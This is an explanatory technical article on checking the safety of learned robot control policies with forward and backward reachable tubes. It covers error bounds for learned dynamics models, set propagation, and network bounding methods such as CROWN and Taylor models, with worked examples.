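# Forward and backward reachable tubes as a safety check for learned control policies

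## What the check asks and the terms it uses

Reachability analysis determines which states a moving system can reach within a fixed time. Engineers use it to check a machine before it runs. They compute the set of all states the machine can pass through, called its reachable tube, and see whether that set contains any state the machine must never enter. The method comes from the verification of computer programs and digital hardware. Researchers later applied it to machines that obey differential equations, and then to neural network controllers. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, classifies a substantial portion of recent work on verifying learned policies as reachability analysis and attributes this to the method's scalability, which comes with some loss of generality.

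### Systems, policies and learned models

The state of a system is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment, such as the two coordinates of a ground robot. An action is what the controller sends to the system at that moment, perhaps a speed and a heading. The dynamics f is the rule by which state and action together fix how the state changes. In continuous time it reads

ẋ = f(x, a),

where x is the state, a the action and ẋ the rate at which the state changes. Many authors work in discrete steps instead, so that f returns the next state.

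A policy π is a fixed rule that picks an action from the current state, a = π(x). Under this policy, the system follows ẋ = f(x, π(x)), so its starting state alone determines its path through the states, called a trajectory. In *BURNS*, Sidrane and Tumova (2025) call the system and its policy together a neural feedback loop when the policy is a neural network.

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy by trying actions, receiving a numerical reward for each, and adjusting the policy to increase the total reward. In model-based reinforcement learning, the program also learns the system's dynamics. *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (Gupta and Hwang, 2020) describes the usual loop. First, a randomly initialised policy controls the system for a while, and the program records transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the resulting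 change of state. The program then trains a neural network, the learned model f̂, to predict these changes by minimising the mean squared error. It uses f̂ to improve the policy, runs the improved policy on the real system, adds the new transitions to the record, and repeats the process from the training step until performance stops rising.

With a learned model, nobody has to write down equations for friction or air drag, since their effects are already in the data. But the policy is then fitted to a model that is wrong somewhere, most likely in regions the data hardly cover, so a policy that clears every obstacle in the model may hit one on the real machine. Penalising collisions during training discourages them but doesn't rule them out.

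### Two problems and a procedure

*Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis* (Mitchell, 2007) specifies a safety problem by a model of the system, an initial set of all permitted starting states, and an unsafe set. A system is unsafe if some trajectory leads from the initial set into the unsafe set. Most practical checks also have a horizon T, the length of time the check covers.

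Gupta and Hwang pose two problems of this type for a given policy. The first, safety verification, is to determine whether every trajectory that starts in the initial set stays out of the unsafe set under the policy and the true dynamics. The answer is yes or no, and it is no if even one initial state leads to the unsafe set. In a master's thesis on the same method, *Safety Verification of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers Using Reachability Analysis*, Gupta also promises a binary answer under bounded noise.

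A bare "no" is little help to someone who has trained a policy, so the second problem is to find the safe subset, the part of the initial set from which no trajectory enters the unsafe set. If that subset is large enough to be useful, an operator can still deploy the policy and restrict where it starts.

Both problems concern the true dynamics f, which nobody has. What stands in for it is the learned model plus a correction,

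ẋ = f̂(x, π(x)) + d, with d in D,

where D is the error set, a bounded set of corrections. For the check to prove anything about the real system, D has to contain the true error at every state that the system visits. Gupta and Hwang's stated assumption is weaker: adding some d from D gives "a closer approximation of the true system dynamics". Closer is not enough for a proof, so their guarantee needs the stronger reading.

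Their procedure then runs in three steps.

1. Bound the error. Compare the learned model's predictions with transitions kept out of its training, and choose D from the mistakes.
2. Compute the forward tube, all states that the system can visit from the initial set within the horizon. If it misses the unsafe set, the verdict is "safe" and the work is over.
3. If the forward tube touches the unsafe set, the verdict is "unsafe". Only then compute the backward tube, all states from which the policy can lead into the unsafe set within the horizon. Remove it from the initial set, and whatever remains is the safe subset.

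If the remainder in step 3 is empty, the policy has no safe start. As far as Gupta and Hwang knew, theirs was the first backward tube computed for a neural-network model.

More recent work also pairs a learned model with a learned policy. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) presents DiffReach, a differentiable reachability tool, so the reachable set can guide the training of both networks. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) gets its error bound from conformal prediction, a statistical technique for building intervals that hold with a chosen probability. Its check therefore establishes that the system is likely to stay in the safe set, at a confidence level fixed beforehand.

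### Reach sets and reach tubes

Papers use these terms loosely, and some of the differences change the result of the safety check. Mitchell distinguishes the reach set, the states that trajectories occupy at exactly one instant, from the reach tube, the states they pass through at any time up to that instant.

One of Mitchell's examples shows why safety needs the tube. A point moves to the right at speed 1 while an input pushes it up or down at a speed of at most 1. It starts anywhere in a rectangle that runs from 0 to 2 horizontally and from 0 to 4 vertically. The unsafe rectangle runs from 2 to 4 horizontally and from 7 to 8 vertically. If the point starts at the top left corner of the initial set and the input always pushes up at full speed, it enters the unsafe rectangle at time 3 and leaves it at time 4. At time 5 every possible trajectory is at horizontal position 5 or beyond, so the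 reach set for that time doesn't overlap the unsafe rectangle, even though one trajectory has already passed through it. The course text *HJ reachability* introduces the tube for the same reason.

### Forward and backward, may and must

A forward computation starts from the initial set and follows trajectories onwards in time. A backward computation starts from the unsafe set and follows them back. In both cases the error d complicates matters, because one start now has many possible trajectories. Write x(t; x₀, d) for the state at time t after a start at x₀, when the error follows the course d. The error may vary from moment to moment as long as it stays in D. With X₀ for the initial set and U for the unsafe set:

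- The forward tube is the set of all x(t; x₀, d) with x₀ in X₀, any admissible d, and t between 0 and T.
- The may-reach backward tube is the set of all x₀ for which *some* admissible d brings x(t; x₀, d) into U at some t up to T.
- The must-reach backward tube is the set of all x₀ for which *every* admissible d does so.

A safety check needs the may-reach tube. The real system's error isn't known in advance, so a start is ruled out if even one admissible error leads to a collision. The must-reach tube contains only the starts that end in a collision under every admissible error. A start in the may-reach tube but outside the must-reach tube ends in a collision under some admissible errors and not under others.

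Mitchell proved that forward and backward may-reach tubes always give the same safety verdict. The forward tube misses the unsafe set exactly when the backward tube misses the initial set, and both happen exactly when the system is safe for every admissible input. The backward tube also shows which initial states can lead to the unsafe set, while the forward tube shows only the states that trajectories reach, with no record of where each began. Mitchell also found backward computation more prone to numerical trouble, which is another reason to run it only after the forward check has returned "unsafe".

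A must-reach tube can include starting points that are missing from the must-reach set of every separate instant. In another example from Mitchell, a point moves left at a speed between 1 and 3, and the target is the interval from −1 to 0. If the point starts at position 1, at speed 3 it is inside the target from time 1/3 to time 2/3, while at speed 1 it arrives only at time 1. It enters the target by time 1 at any speed in this range, so the start belongs to the must-reach tube for a horizon of 1. But there is no single instant at which the point is inside the target at all speeds, so the union of the must-reach sets leaves this start out. The may-reach tube, however, is the union of the may-reach sets.

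Mitchell calls may-reach "maximal" and must-reach "minimal", but other authors use these terms differently. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (Wetzlinger and Althoff, 2023) lists several conflicting definitions, which differ in whether the control or the disturbance comes first and in which of the two is quantified by "for all". Wetzlinger and Althoff drop the adjectives and put the logical quantifiers in the names of their sets.

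Some of these conflicts come from differences in the question being studied. Much of the literature leaves the control free, so the backward tube of an obstacle contains the states from which no control can prevent a collision. Here the policy is fixed, and the tube is generally larger because it also contains states from which this policy may crash even though a better one would avoid the obstacle. Gupta and Hwang's printed definition of the backward tube applies "for all" to the error, which suits a goal that the system should reach despite the error. They add that an unsafe target needs the opposite treatment.

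### Over- and under-approximation

Sidrane and Tumova point out that exact reachable sets typically cannot be computed for systems more complicated than linear ones. A computed tube is therefore nearly always an approximation. An over-approximation always contains the true set, and an under-approximation always lies inside it.

A safety proof requires an over-approximation, which is a set that contains the whole forward tube. If this set does not touch the unsafe set, neither does the tube. If it does touch the unsafe set, the verdict "unsafe" may be a false alarm, because the contact may lie entirely outside the true tube. Contact between an under-approximation and the unsafe set proves that some admissible error leads to failure, but a lack of contact proves nothing.

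When the target is an unsafe set, an over-approximated backward tube removes some safe starting states from the initial set along with all the unsafe ones. The remaining states are an under-approximation of the safe subset. When the target is a goal, an under-approximated backward set is preferable, and Sidrane and Tumova compute such sets because every state in them is certain to reach the goal.

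### What "exhaustive" means

Gupta and Hwang call reachability analysis an exhaustive technique. An alternative is to run the policy many times from random starting states and watch for failures. A single failure shows that the policy is unsafe, but testing this way can't prove that it is safe, because there are infinitely many possible starting states.

Sampling is still informative, and it is easy to work out how informative. Suppose that a fraction p of the starts fails, and that each run draws its start independently and evenly from the initial set. The chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To see at least one failure with 95% probability, that chance has to fall to 0.05, which gives

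n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

For p = 0.0001, or one bad start in ten thousand, this comes to about 30,000 runs. For one in a million, it is about three million. If all 30,000 runs are clean, p is unlikely to be as large as 0.0001, but it may still be above zero.

The error makes sampling in a simulator harder, because each run has to draw an error sequence as well as a starting state. The dangerous sequence is often the one that pushes the same way at every step. If a run has 28 steps and the error at each step is equally likely to push forwards or backwards, the chance of 28 forward pushes in a row is about one in 268 million, so random draws will almost never produce it.

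Reachability analysis covers these cases by working on sets of states. *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2014) compares it to an exhaustive, breadth-first simulation. An ordinary simulation follows one starting state and one sequence of disturbances to the end before beginning the next. The set-based version takes all the states reachable at one step and computes every state that any admissible input can lead to at the next. Each step takes far more computation than a step of a single run, but it covers every starting state and every error sequence, including the 28 forward pushes.

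All of this holds only for the learned model with its error set. If the true error falls outside D somewhere, the real system can take a path outside the tube. Test runs on the real machine don't have this weakness, because they follow the true dynamics, but most laboratories could not manage 30,000 runs of a physical robot.

### A cart on a line

A small example makes it possible to follow each step by hand. A cart moves along a straight line, and its state is a single number, its position x. The policy commands speed 1 at every position. According to the learned model the cart moves at exactly the commanded speed, while the real cart is off by an error d:

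ẋ = 1 + d, with d in D.

The error set D is an interval around zero. Its width is not fixed yet because the example is meant to show the effect of different widths.

The cart starts in the initial set [0, 2]. The unsafe set, [5, 6], could be a stretch of missing track, and the horizon is 2.8. Gupta and Hwang's first problem is to determine whether any start between 0 and 2, combined with any course of the error inside D, puts the cart between 5 and 6 at some time up to 2.8. If so, the second problem is to find the starts from which this cannot happen.

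## Bounding the error of the learned model

An engineer has to derive the error set D from data, by comparing the machine's recorded behavior with the predictions of the learned model f̂. The recordings cover only finitely many states, so the hard part is extending the bound to the states in between.

### Three standard deviations

The simplest recipe has four steps.

1. Split the recorded transitions into a training set and a validation set, and train f̂ on the training set alone.
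2. For each validation transition, subtract the predicted change of state from the observed one. The difference is the residual, the correction d that would have made the prediction exact. It has one component per dimension of the state.
3. Compute the standard deviation σ of the residuals in each dimension.
4. Let the error in that dimension range from −3σ to 3σ. Together these intervals form a box, and the box is D.

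Gupta and Hwang did this for a simulated ground robot whose state is its x and y coordinates. They trained three models on different amounts of data.

| Training samples | σ in x | σ in y | Error in x | Error in y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.00114 | 0.00120 | ±0.00342 | ±0.00360 |
| 600 | 0.00045 | 0.00053 | ±0.00135 | ±0.00159 |
| 1,000 | 0.00031 | 0.00042 | ±0.00093 | ±0.00126 |

Even the widest box, at 0.00342, is only about half a percent of the radius of the robot's starting circle, which is 0.7. But this is the error of a single prediction, and errors accumulate over the horizon.

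If the residuals follow a normal distribution around zero, three standard deviations cover 99.7% of them in each dimension. For an arbitrary distribution, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only 8/9, or about 89%. The box also misses systematic errors, because the standard deviation measures spread around the mean. If a model's errors have a mean of 0.002 and a standard deviation of 0.0003, the box is ±0.0009 and excludes nearly all of them. Centring the box on the mean residual instead of zero corrects this.

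Errors concentrated in one place are harder to deal with. Suppose the residual is ±0.0005 on 99% of the validation transitions and ±0.01 on the remaining 1%, all recorded on one slippery patch of floor. Then σ is about 0.0011 and the box is ±0.0034, so it excludes every transition on the patch. A robot's error is therefore outside D the whole time it is crossing the patch.

Using the largest validation residual instead of 3σ removes the assumption of normality. If n validation transitions and one new transition are independent draws from the same distribution, the new residual exceeds the largest of the n with probability at most 1/(n + 1). This probability is still an average over the distribution that produced the data, which usually come from earlier versions of the policy, so it makes sense to record the validation transitions under the policy about to be checked.

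### Change per step and rate of change

Gupta and Hwang's network predicts the change in state from one recorded moment to the next, so its residuals are distances per step. The tube equation ẋ = f̂(x, π(x)) + d requires rates, which are distances per second. Their printed equations use the network's output as the rate without converting it.

If a step lasts h seconds, the prediction and the residual must both be divided by h to give rates per second. For example, when h = 0.1, a robot moving at speed 1 covers 0.1 per step. Without the division, the equation would use a speed of 0.1 per second, and a tube computed for five seconds would contain only the robot's motion in the first half second. Dividing by h changes the box of ±0.00342 per step to ±0.0342 per second. Measuring time in steps also works, as long as the horizon is in steps too.

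Both repairs are approximate, because the change over a step gives the average rate during the step, while the equation uses the rate at each instant. By Taylor's theorem, the two rates differ by at most hA/2 in each dimension, where A is the largest acceleration in that dimension. D must be widened by this bound, which is 0.025 for h = 0.1 and A = 0.5, nearly as large as the modelling error.

Some methods start from rates of change. *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues, 2014) differentiates the recorded states numerically before computing residuals. This amplifies sensor noise. If each position reading may be off by η, the rate computed from two readings taken h apart may be off by 2η/h. Another option is to stay in discrete time, where the tube computation applies f̂ once per step and adds a per-step error, but this leaves the moments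 between steps unchecked. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning* has separate engines for discrete-time and continuous-time models, which makes the choice of units explicit.

### Gaussian processes

The three-sigma box is the same at every state. A Gaussian process gives each state its own interval. It is a probability distribution over functions, in which the values at nearby states are strongly correlated. A formula called the kernel sets how quickly the correlation fades with distance. Conditioning the distribution on the measured residuals yields a mean d̄(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for the error at each state x. Akametalu and colleagues then use

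D(x) = [d̄(x) − mσ(x), d̄(x) + mσ(x)],

with m = 2 for 95.5% confidence or m = 3 for 99.7%.

Unlike the σ of the simple recipe, σ(x) measures how uncertain the error is at a particular state, so it is small near a measurement and large far from all of them. The mean d̄(x) accounts for any systematic error.

The method assumes that the error is a fixed function of the state, that the kernel describes its smoothness correctly, and that the measurement noise is Gaussian. Akametalu and colleagues use a very smooth kernel and choose its parameters to maximize the probability of the recorded data. If the error jumps, for example where a wheel rolls from carpet onto tile, the intervals near the jump are likely to be too narrow.

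Gupta and Hwang object that most modern reinforcement learning violates the Gaussian-process assumption because it uses neural networks. The objection is fair when a Gaussian process models the whole dynamics, but it is weaker here because one can fit the process to the residuals of a neural network. Akametalu and colleagues also used a Gaussian process only for what their known equations left out. The more serious obstacle is the amount of computation, which grows with the cube of the number of measurements because exact regression inverts a matrix with one row per measurement.

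The coverage is also weaker than it looks. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, choose a probability p and set the width so that D(x) contains the error at any single state with that probability. For n error components the multiplier is

z = √2 · erf⁻¹(p^(1/n)),

where erf is the Gauss error function. With two components and p = 0.95, z is about 2.24. But a trajectory passes through infinitely many states, and the tube needs the bound at all of them. At 100 states with independent errors, 99.7% at each would leave only a 74% chance that all 100 intervals are right. Correlation between neighbouring states improves on that figure by an amount that is hard to compute. Fisac and colleagues report that numerical methods could handle only about 25 states at once.

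They therefore fall back on a local test during operation. The learning program keeps control while the error at the current state is sufficiently likely to lie in D(x), and otherwise a safe controller takes over. In their experiment, a small quadrotor was learning to fly a vertical path near the ground when a fan came on, creating a disturbance that wasn't in its data. The quadrotor could hit the ground without the test, but retreated from the disturbed region when the test was used. Because the test runs during operation, it can't be part of a check carried out before deployment.

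A Gaussian process can also give a bound at every state, under a stronger assumption. *Learning-based Parameterized Barrier Function for Safety-Critical Control of Unknown Systems* (2024) assumes that the error belongs to the space of functions that the kernel generates, and derives a deterministic bound η(x) from that. This assumption is hard to verify.

### Lipschitz bounds

If a function has Lipschitz constant L, its values at any two points differ by at most L times the distance between them. When L is known for the model's error, a residual measured at one point limits the error at all the points around it.

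Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, build a uniform bound this way. Take a region of states and actions. Let e be the largest residual among the samples in it, and b the largest distance from any point of the region to its nearest sample. The error anywhere in the region is then at most

ε = L·b + e.

The proof applies the triangle inequality once. The error at a new point is at most the residual at the nearest sample, which is at most e, plus the change in error between the two points, which is at most L·b. In the paper's one-dimensional example, L is 0.1919, b is 0.3633 and e is 0.1161, which gives ε ≈ 0.186. The samples can even be the training data, because L limits how much the error can change between a sample and an unseen point.

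The error bound then depends on L, which cannot be computed exactly for unknown dynamics. To estimate it, Knuth and colleagues draw many pairs of samples, divide the difference in error by the distance for each pair, and keep the largest ratio. They repeat this with fresh pairs, fit a distribution from extreme value theory to the maxima, and take its upper endpoint plus a margin. The result exceeds the true L with a chosen probability, 0.975 in their experiments, but this is strictly guaranteed only in the limit of infinitely many pairs. If the stated probability is correct, the error bound holds with that probability at every point of the region simultaneously, which the per-state intervals of Fisac and colleagues do not guarantee.

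The method assumes deterministic dynamics. If noise makes the same state and action lead to two different outcomes, the slope between the two recordings is infinite.

It also needs dense data. For a system with two state dimensions, Knuth and colleagues used 9,000 training transitions and another 1,000 to estimate L, and got ε = 0.215. For a quadrotor with six state dimensions, they used nine million and one million. Halving b takes about 2ⁿ times as many samples, where n is the total number of state and action dimensions. A fixed policy requires fewer samples because the state determines the action, so the samples need to cover only the states. The constant must then account for how sharply the action changes with the state. If the policy has Lipschitz constant K, replacing L with L√(1 + K²) is enough.

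In *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data*, Choi, Strong and colleagues (2025) do without the learned model. They record the system's velocity at each sampled state and use a Lipschitz constant L of the dynamics themselves. For the same action, the velocity at another state differs from the recorded one by at most L times the distance between the two states. This avoids training a model, but the error of a good learned model varies more slowly from state to state than the dynamics do, so its bound widens less between samples.

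### Simulation-gap functions

A simulation-gap function is a Lipschitz bound that varies with state and action. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2024), in *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps*, introduced it to compare a simple mathematical model with a detailed physics simulator that stands in for the real machine. With f̂ for the model and f for the simulator, the gap in dimension i satisfies

|fᵢ(x, a) − f̂ᵢ(x, a)| ≤ γᵢ(x, a) = qᵢ·pᵢ(x, a) + Lᵢ·b.

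Here pᵢ is a list of functions that the user picks, such as 1, x₁ and x₁², and qᵢ is a list of weights. An optimisation program finds the weights that make the largest value of qᵢ·pᵢ as small as possible while keeping qᵢ·pᵢ at least as large as every measured difference. The term Lᵢ·b accounts for the points between samples, as in the bound of Knuth and colleagues. Lᵢ is the sum of two Lipschitz constants, one for the difference between simulator and model and one for the fitted function.

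Every point in the state space must lie within b of a sampled state, and the data must include every action from every sampled state. For a pendulum with two state dimensions and 25 possible torques, b = 0.0022 takes about 41,000 states on a square grid, or roughly a million state-action pairs. Collecting them and solving the program took 1.9 hours. For the pendulum's angular velocity, the largest value of γ was 0.2028 at b = 0.0110, 0.0659 at b = 0.0056 and 0.0555 at b = 0.0022. The last refinement needed more than six times as many samples and lowered the bound by about a sixth. Denser data shrink only the Lipschitz term, not the measured differences.

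The guarantee holds if the Lipschitz constants are correct. Sangeerth and colleagues describe it as 100% correct, but they estimate the constants from finite data and give no probability that the estimates are right. The guarantee also applies to the simulator, so any difference between the simulator and the machine adds further error.

A poor choice of the functions pᵢ makes the bound loose, so Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, replaced qᵢ·pᵢ with a neural network. The Lipschitz term now includes the network's constant, which can cancel the improvement. For a wheeled robot, they allowed a network constant of 10. With their sample spacing, their formula then adds about 0.2 to a network output of at most 0.11. The robot moves at most 0.3 along either axis in one step, so the bound can be as large as the motion itself. Data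 collection and training took about a day and a half.

Both versions assume that the simulator is deterministic. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap tested what happens when it isn't, by running a controller built on the deterministic gap 1,000 times from one start in a simulator with random noise. It collided 44 times. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, therefore bound the distance between the model's prediction and the simulator's mean next state:

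|E[fᵢ(x, a, w)] − f̂ᵢ(x, a)| ≤ γᵢ(x, a) = qᵢ·pᵢ(x, a) + Lᵢ·b + δᵢ,

where w is the noise, E the average over it, and δᵢ a margin for estimating that average from repeated runs. They need a bound on the variance of the next state, and they ran each state and action 1,000 times, which took 8.7 hours. A controller built on this gap had no collisions in 1,000 runs.

The theorem supports less than that result suggests. It covers only the mean, and individual runs can crash even when the average path avoids every obstacle. Sangeerth and colleagues state that the bound holds with 95.95% confidence, but putting their printed variance and margins into their formula gives about 57%. Their proof also applies Chebyshev's inequality to one state and action at a time, so it establishes a probability for each pair separately, as with the Gaussian process. Computing a tube for a noisy system would require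 D to contain the range of the noise as well as the error in the mean.

### The region where the bound holds

Each of these bounds holds only in some region R of the state space, either where the samples cover it or where the assumptions are plausible. Outside R, the error could be arbitrarily large. In a two-dimensional test by Knuth and colleagues, plans that were not restricted to the region led to deviations of up to 15.2 from the intended path, even with a feedback controller correcting for them. When plans stayed inside the region, the deviation never exceeded 0.199, within the guaranteed bound of 0.215.

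So the computed tube has to lie inside R. The tube is valid only while the system stays in R, but because trajectories are continuous, it can still be used to show that the system does stay there. Suppose the forward tube, computed with D, lies strictly inside R, but some real trajectory leaves R. Its error is in D up to the moment it leaves, so the tube still contains it at that moment. Since the tube is strictly inside R, the trajectory can't be leaving, which is a contradiction. In discrete time, the same argument is an induction over steps.

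*Approximation and Controllability of Nonlinear Control-Affine Systems* (2026) uses this reasoning to fix the region before training. It uses limits on how fast the true dynamics can grow to construct a bounded set that no trajectory of the model leaves within the horizon, provided the model's error is at most 1 on that set. The set shows where to collect data, but its radius grows exponentially with the horizon, so it may be far larger than the tube.

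How to identify R depends on the method. With a Lipschitz bound, R consists of the points within a fixed distance of a sample. With a Gaussian process, R has no sharp border. The interval widens away from the data to a limit set by the kernel, so far from the data the bound depends only on the kernel. The three-sigma method does not specify a region. Gupta and Hwang assume that the same D holds at every state.

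For neural networks, *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) uses an ensemble of several networks trained to predict the same transitions. Each network outputs a prediction and an estimate of the noise. The total variance at each state and action is the sum of this noise and the disagreement among the networks. If the noise's share of the total exceeds a threshold, that state-action pair belongs to the "certain set". The safety filter accepts a sequence of actions only if its predicted reachable sets stay inside both the permitted states and the certain set. The certain set grows as training adds data. Networks trained on the same data can agree on a wrong prediction, but Frauenknecht and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the model's bias is negligible inside the certain set.

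If the tube sticks out of R, the remedy is more data in the right place:

1. Fit f̂ and D to the data, and mark the region R.
2. Compute the forward tube with this D.
3. If the tube lies inside R, stop.
4. If it doesn't, record transitions in the part that sticks out and go back to step 1.

Suppose the recorded transitions for the cart in the first section cover positions 0 to 4. At the commanded speed, a cart that starts at 2 reaches 4.8 by the end of the horizon, so there is no error bound for the last 0.8. Extending the bound requires new transitions from just short of the missing track at 5. An engineer can collect them without full runs by starting the cart at 4 and braking well before 5.

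The loop may take several rounds, because new data can reveal larger errors. These widen D and therefore the tube, which may then leave the new R as well. If that keeps happening, the loop can finish only with a shorter horizon or a smaller initial set. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning* addresses the same problem during training by penalising models whose reachable sets grow quickly. This changes the model but not the real machine, so D has to be measured again after training.

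Collecting the extra data can be dangerous, so Choi and colleagues keep each round of experiments inside the safe set computed in the previous round. They tried this on a simulated XV-15, an aircraft whose rotors tilt to switch between vertical and forward flight. The first round had 50 flights of one second each, and each later round had 20. No flight became unsafe, and after 20 rounds the computed safe set filled 51.6% of the true set's volume. Their safe set assumes that the controller can choose its actions freely, so this figure doesn't apply to a fixed policy. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) runs a similar loop with a Gaussian process, refitting the bound and updating the safe set as measurements arrive.

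### A constant error set or one that varies

A constant D is easier to compute with and to audit because it is just one interval per dimension, but it must be wide enough to cover the worst error anywhere in R. *Learning-based Parameterized Barrier Function for Safety-Critical Control of Unknown Systems* obtains a constant bound by taking the maximum of η(x) over all states, so a single badly modelled region determines the width everywhere.

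In the cart example, using a constant error set can change the result from "safe" to "unsafe". Suppose the cart's speed error is at most 0.02 up to position 4 and at most 0.10 beyond it. If D is ±0.10 everywhere, a cart that starts at 2 can reach 2 + 2.8 × 1.10 = 5.08, which is on the missing track, so the result is "unsafe". If D varies with position, the cart needs at least 2/1.02 ≈ 1.96 time units to reach position 4. It covers at most 0.92 in the remaining 0.84 time units, so it gets no further than 4.92 and the result is "safe".

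A varying set has to be correct in more places than a constant one. In the example, the "safe" verdict depends on the larger errors beginning at position 4, as the data indicate. If they already begin at 3, the cart can reach 5.00 and the verdict no longer holds. Fisac and colleagues describe the same tension for any bound, since one that is too wide leaves little room to operate and one that is too narrow makes the guarantee inapplicable to the real system. A varying set is worth the extra data when a constant D gives the verdict "unsafe", but is unnecessary when the constant D already gives "safe". Dividing R into a few zones with a constant bound in each is often enough to show whether an "unsafe" verdict was a false alarm.

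## Computing the forward tube and reading the verdict

After choosing the error set D, the engineer computes the forward tube. Most tools for neural-network policies use set propagation, which pushes a simple shape, such as a box, through the system one time step at a time. A single step is easy to compute, but keeping the shape small over many steps is difficult. A tube that is too large touches the unsafe set even when the policy is safe.

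### One step of set propagation

In discrete time, the learned model f̂ returns the next state, and D contains its error per step. Let X₀ be the initial set, or a box around it, and suppose the box Xₖ contains every state the system can occupy after k steps. Computing the next box, Xₖ₊₁, takes four operations.

1. Bound the policy. Find a range of actions Aₖ that contains π(x) for every state x in Xₖ.
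2. Push both through the model. Find a box that contains f̂(x, a) for every x in Xₖ and every a in Aₖ.
3. Add the error set. If the error in one dimension lies between −0.01 and 0.01, move both faces of the box in that dimension outwards by 0.01. The result is Xₖ₊₁.
4. See whether Xₖ₊₁ touches the unsafe set, then repeat from Xₖ₊₁ until the horizon.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, prove by induction that a sequence of this kind contains every reachable state. If Xₖ contains every state reachable after k steps, then each next state comes from some x in Xₖ, some action in Aₖ and some error in D. The operations cover every such combination, so Xₖ₊₁ contains each next state too. The proof requires only that no bound is too tight, so loose bounds make the boxes larger but can't make a "safe" verdict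 wrong.

Loose bounds can make a "safe" verdict unobtainable, though. Suppose the state is one number x, the policy is a = −x/2, and the next state is x + a. If x lies in [−1, 1], the actions lie in [−0.5, 0.5], and adding the two ranges gives [−1.5, 1.5]. The true next state is x/2, which stays within [−0.5, 0.5]. The computed range grows by half at every step, while the true range halves. In *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021) attribute this looseness to the assumption that the policy could output either of its extreme actions at every state. A tighter method has to keep track of which action goes with which state.

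### Linear bounds on a network

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. It bounds a network's output between two linear functions of its input. They originally developed it to certify that small changes to an input cannot alter a network's classification.

The method starts from single neurons. A neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and applies an activation function, often the ReLU, max(0, z). Suppose z can range from l to u. If l and u have the same sign, the ReLU is a straight line over that range and needs no approximation. If l is negative and u positive, the ReLU has a kink at zero, and CROWN encloses it between two lines:

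- The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, u(z − l)/(u − l).
- The lower line passes through zero. Its slope can be anything from 0 to 1, and the usual choice is 1 if u is at least as large as −l, and 0 otherwise.

Take a policy with two hidden neurons, p = ReLU(x + 0.5) and q = ReLU(x − 0.5), and output a = q − p. Again x lies in [−1, 1] and the next state is x + a. The input to p runs from −0.5 to 1.5 and the input to q from −1.5 to 0.5, so the lines are

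x + 0.5 ≤ p ≤ 0.75x + 0.75,

0 ≤ q ≤ 0.25x + 0.25.

The output contains q with a positive sign and p with a negative one. Its upper bound is therefore the upper line of q minus the lower line of p, and its lower bound is the lower line of q minus the upper line of p:

−0.75x − 0.75 ≤ a ≤ −0.75x − 0.25.

Adding x to all three parts puts the next state between 0.25x − 0.75 and 0.25x − 0.25. Over x in [−1, 1] this gives the interval [−1, 0], which here is the true range. With separate ranges, p lies in [0, 1.5] and q in [0, 0.5], so a lies in [−1.5, 0.5] and the next state in [−2.5, 1.5], an interval four times as wide. Both methods give the same range for the action, so the gain comes entirely from the term −0.75x, which partly cancels the x it is added to.

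In a deeper network, CROWN works backwards from the output, replacing each neuron with its upper or lower bounding line, depending on the sign of the weight, until only the input remains. This lets terms from different neurons cancel before CROWN computes a numerical range. If the learned dynamics model is also a network, an engineer can combine it with the policy into one network that maps the current state to the next, and bound that network's output.

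### Taylor models

For a continuous-time system, the bounds also have to follow the state as time passes. A Taylor model is a polynomial in the starting state and the elapsed time, plus an interval, called the remainder, that contains the polynomial's error.

A small equation shows how a tool builds one. Let ẋ = −x, with a start x₀ anywhere in [1, 2] and a time step of 0.1. The exact solution satisfies

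x(τ) = x₀ − ∫₀^τ x(s) ds.

1. Choose a polynomial. Putting the constant x₀ into the integral gives x₀(1 − τ).
2. Guess a remainder, say [−0.02, 0.02].
3. Put polynomial and remainder together into the integral. The result is x₀(1 − τ) again, plus x₀τ²/2, plus at most 0.1 times the guessed remainder in either direction. Everything beyond the polynomial lies in [−0.002, 0.012].
4. Compare. This interval lies inside the guess, which proves that the guess contains the true remainder. If it did not, the tool would widen the guess or shorten the step.

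The true solution after 0.1 time units is about 0.9048x₀. This exceeds the polynomial's 0.9x₀ by at most 0.0097, so the remainder contains the difference. Repeating step 3 with the narrower interval tightens the remainder further.

The error set enters through the integral. With an error of up to 0.1 in the rate, the integral changes by up to 0.01 in either direction over the step, so the interval becomes [−0.012, 0.022]. The guess of ±0.02 now fails, but a guess of ±0.03 succeeds.

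*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* combines Taylor models with CROWN in its tool DiffReach. Two linear bounds with the same slope form a Taylor model. For example, the two-neuron policy above can be written as −0.75x − 0.5 with the remainder [−0.25, 0.25]. DiffReach constrains CROWN to return bounds with equal slopes, so the network's output can go directly into the Taylor model for the dynamics. Earlier tools typically reduced the output to a box first, which lost the dependence of the action on the state.

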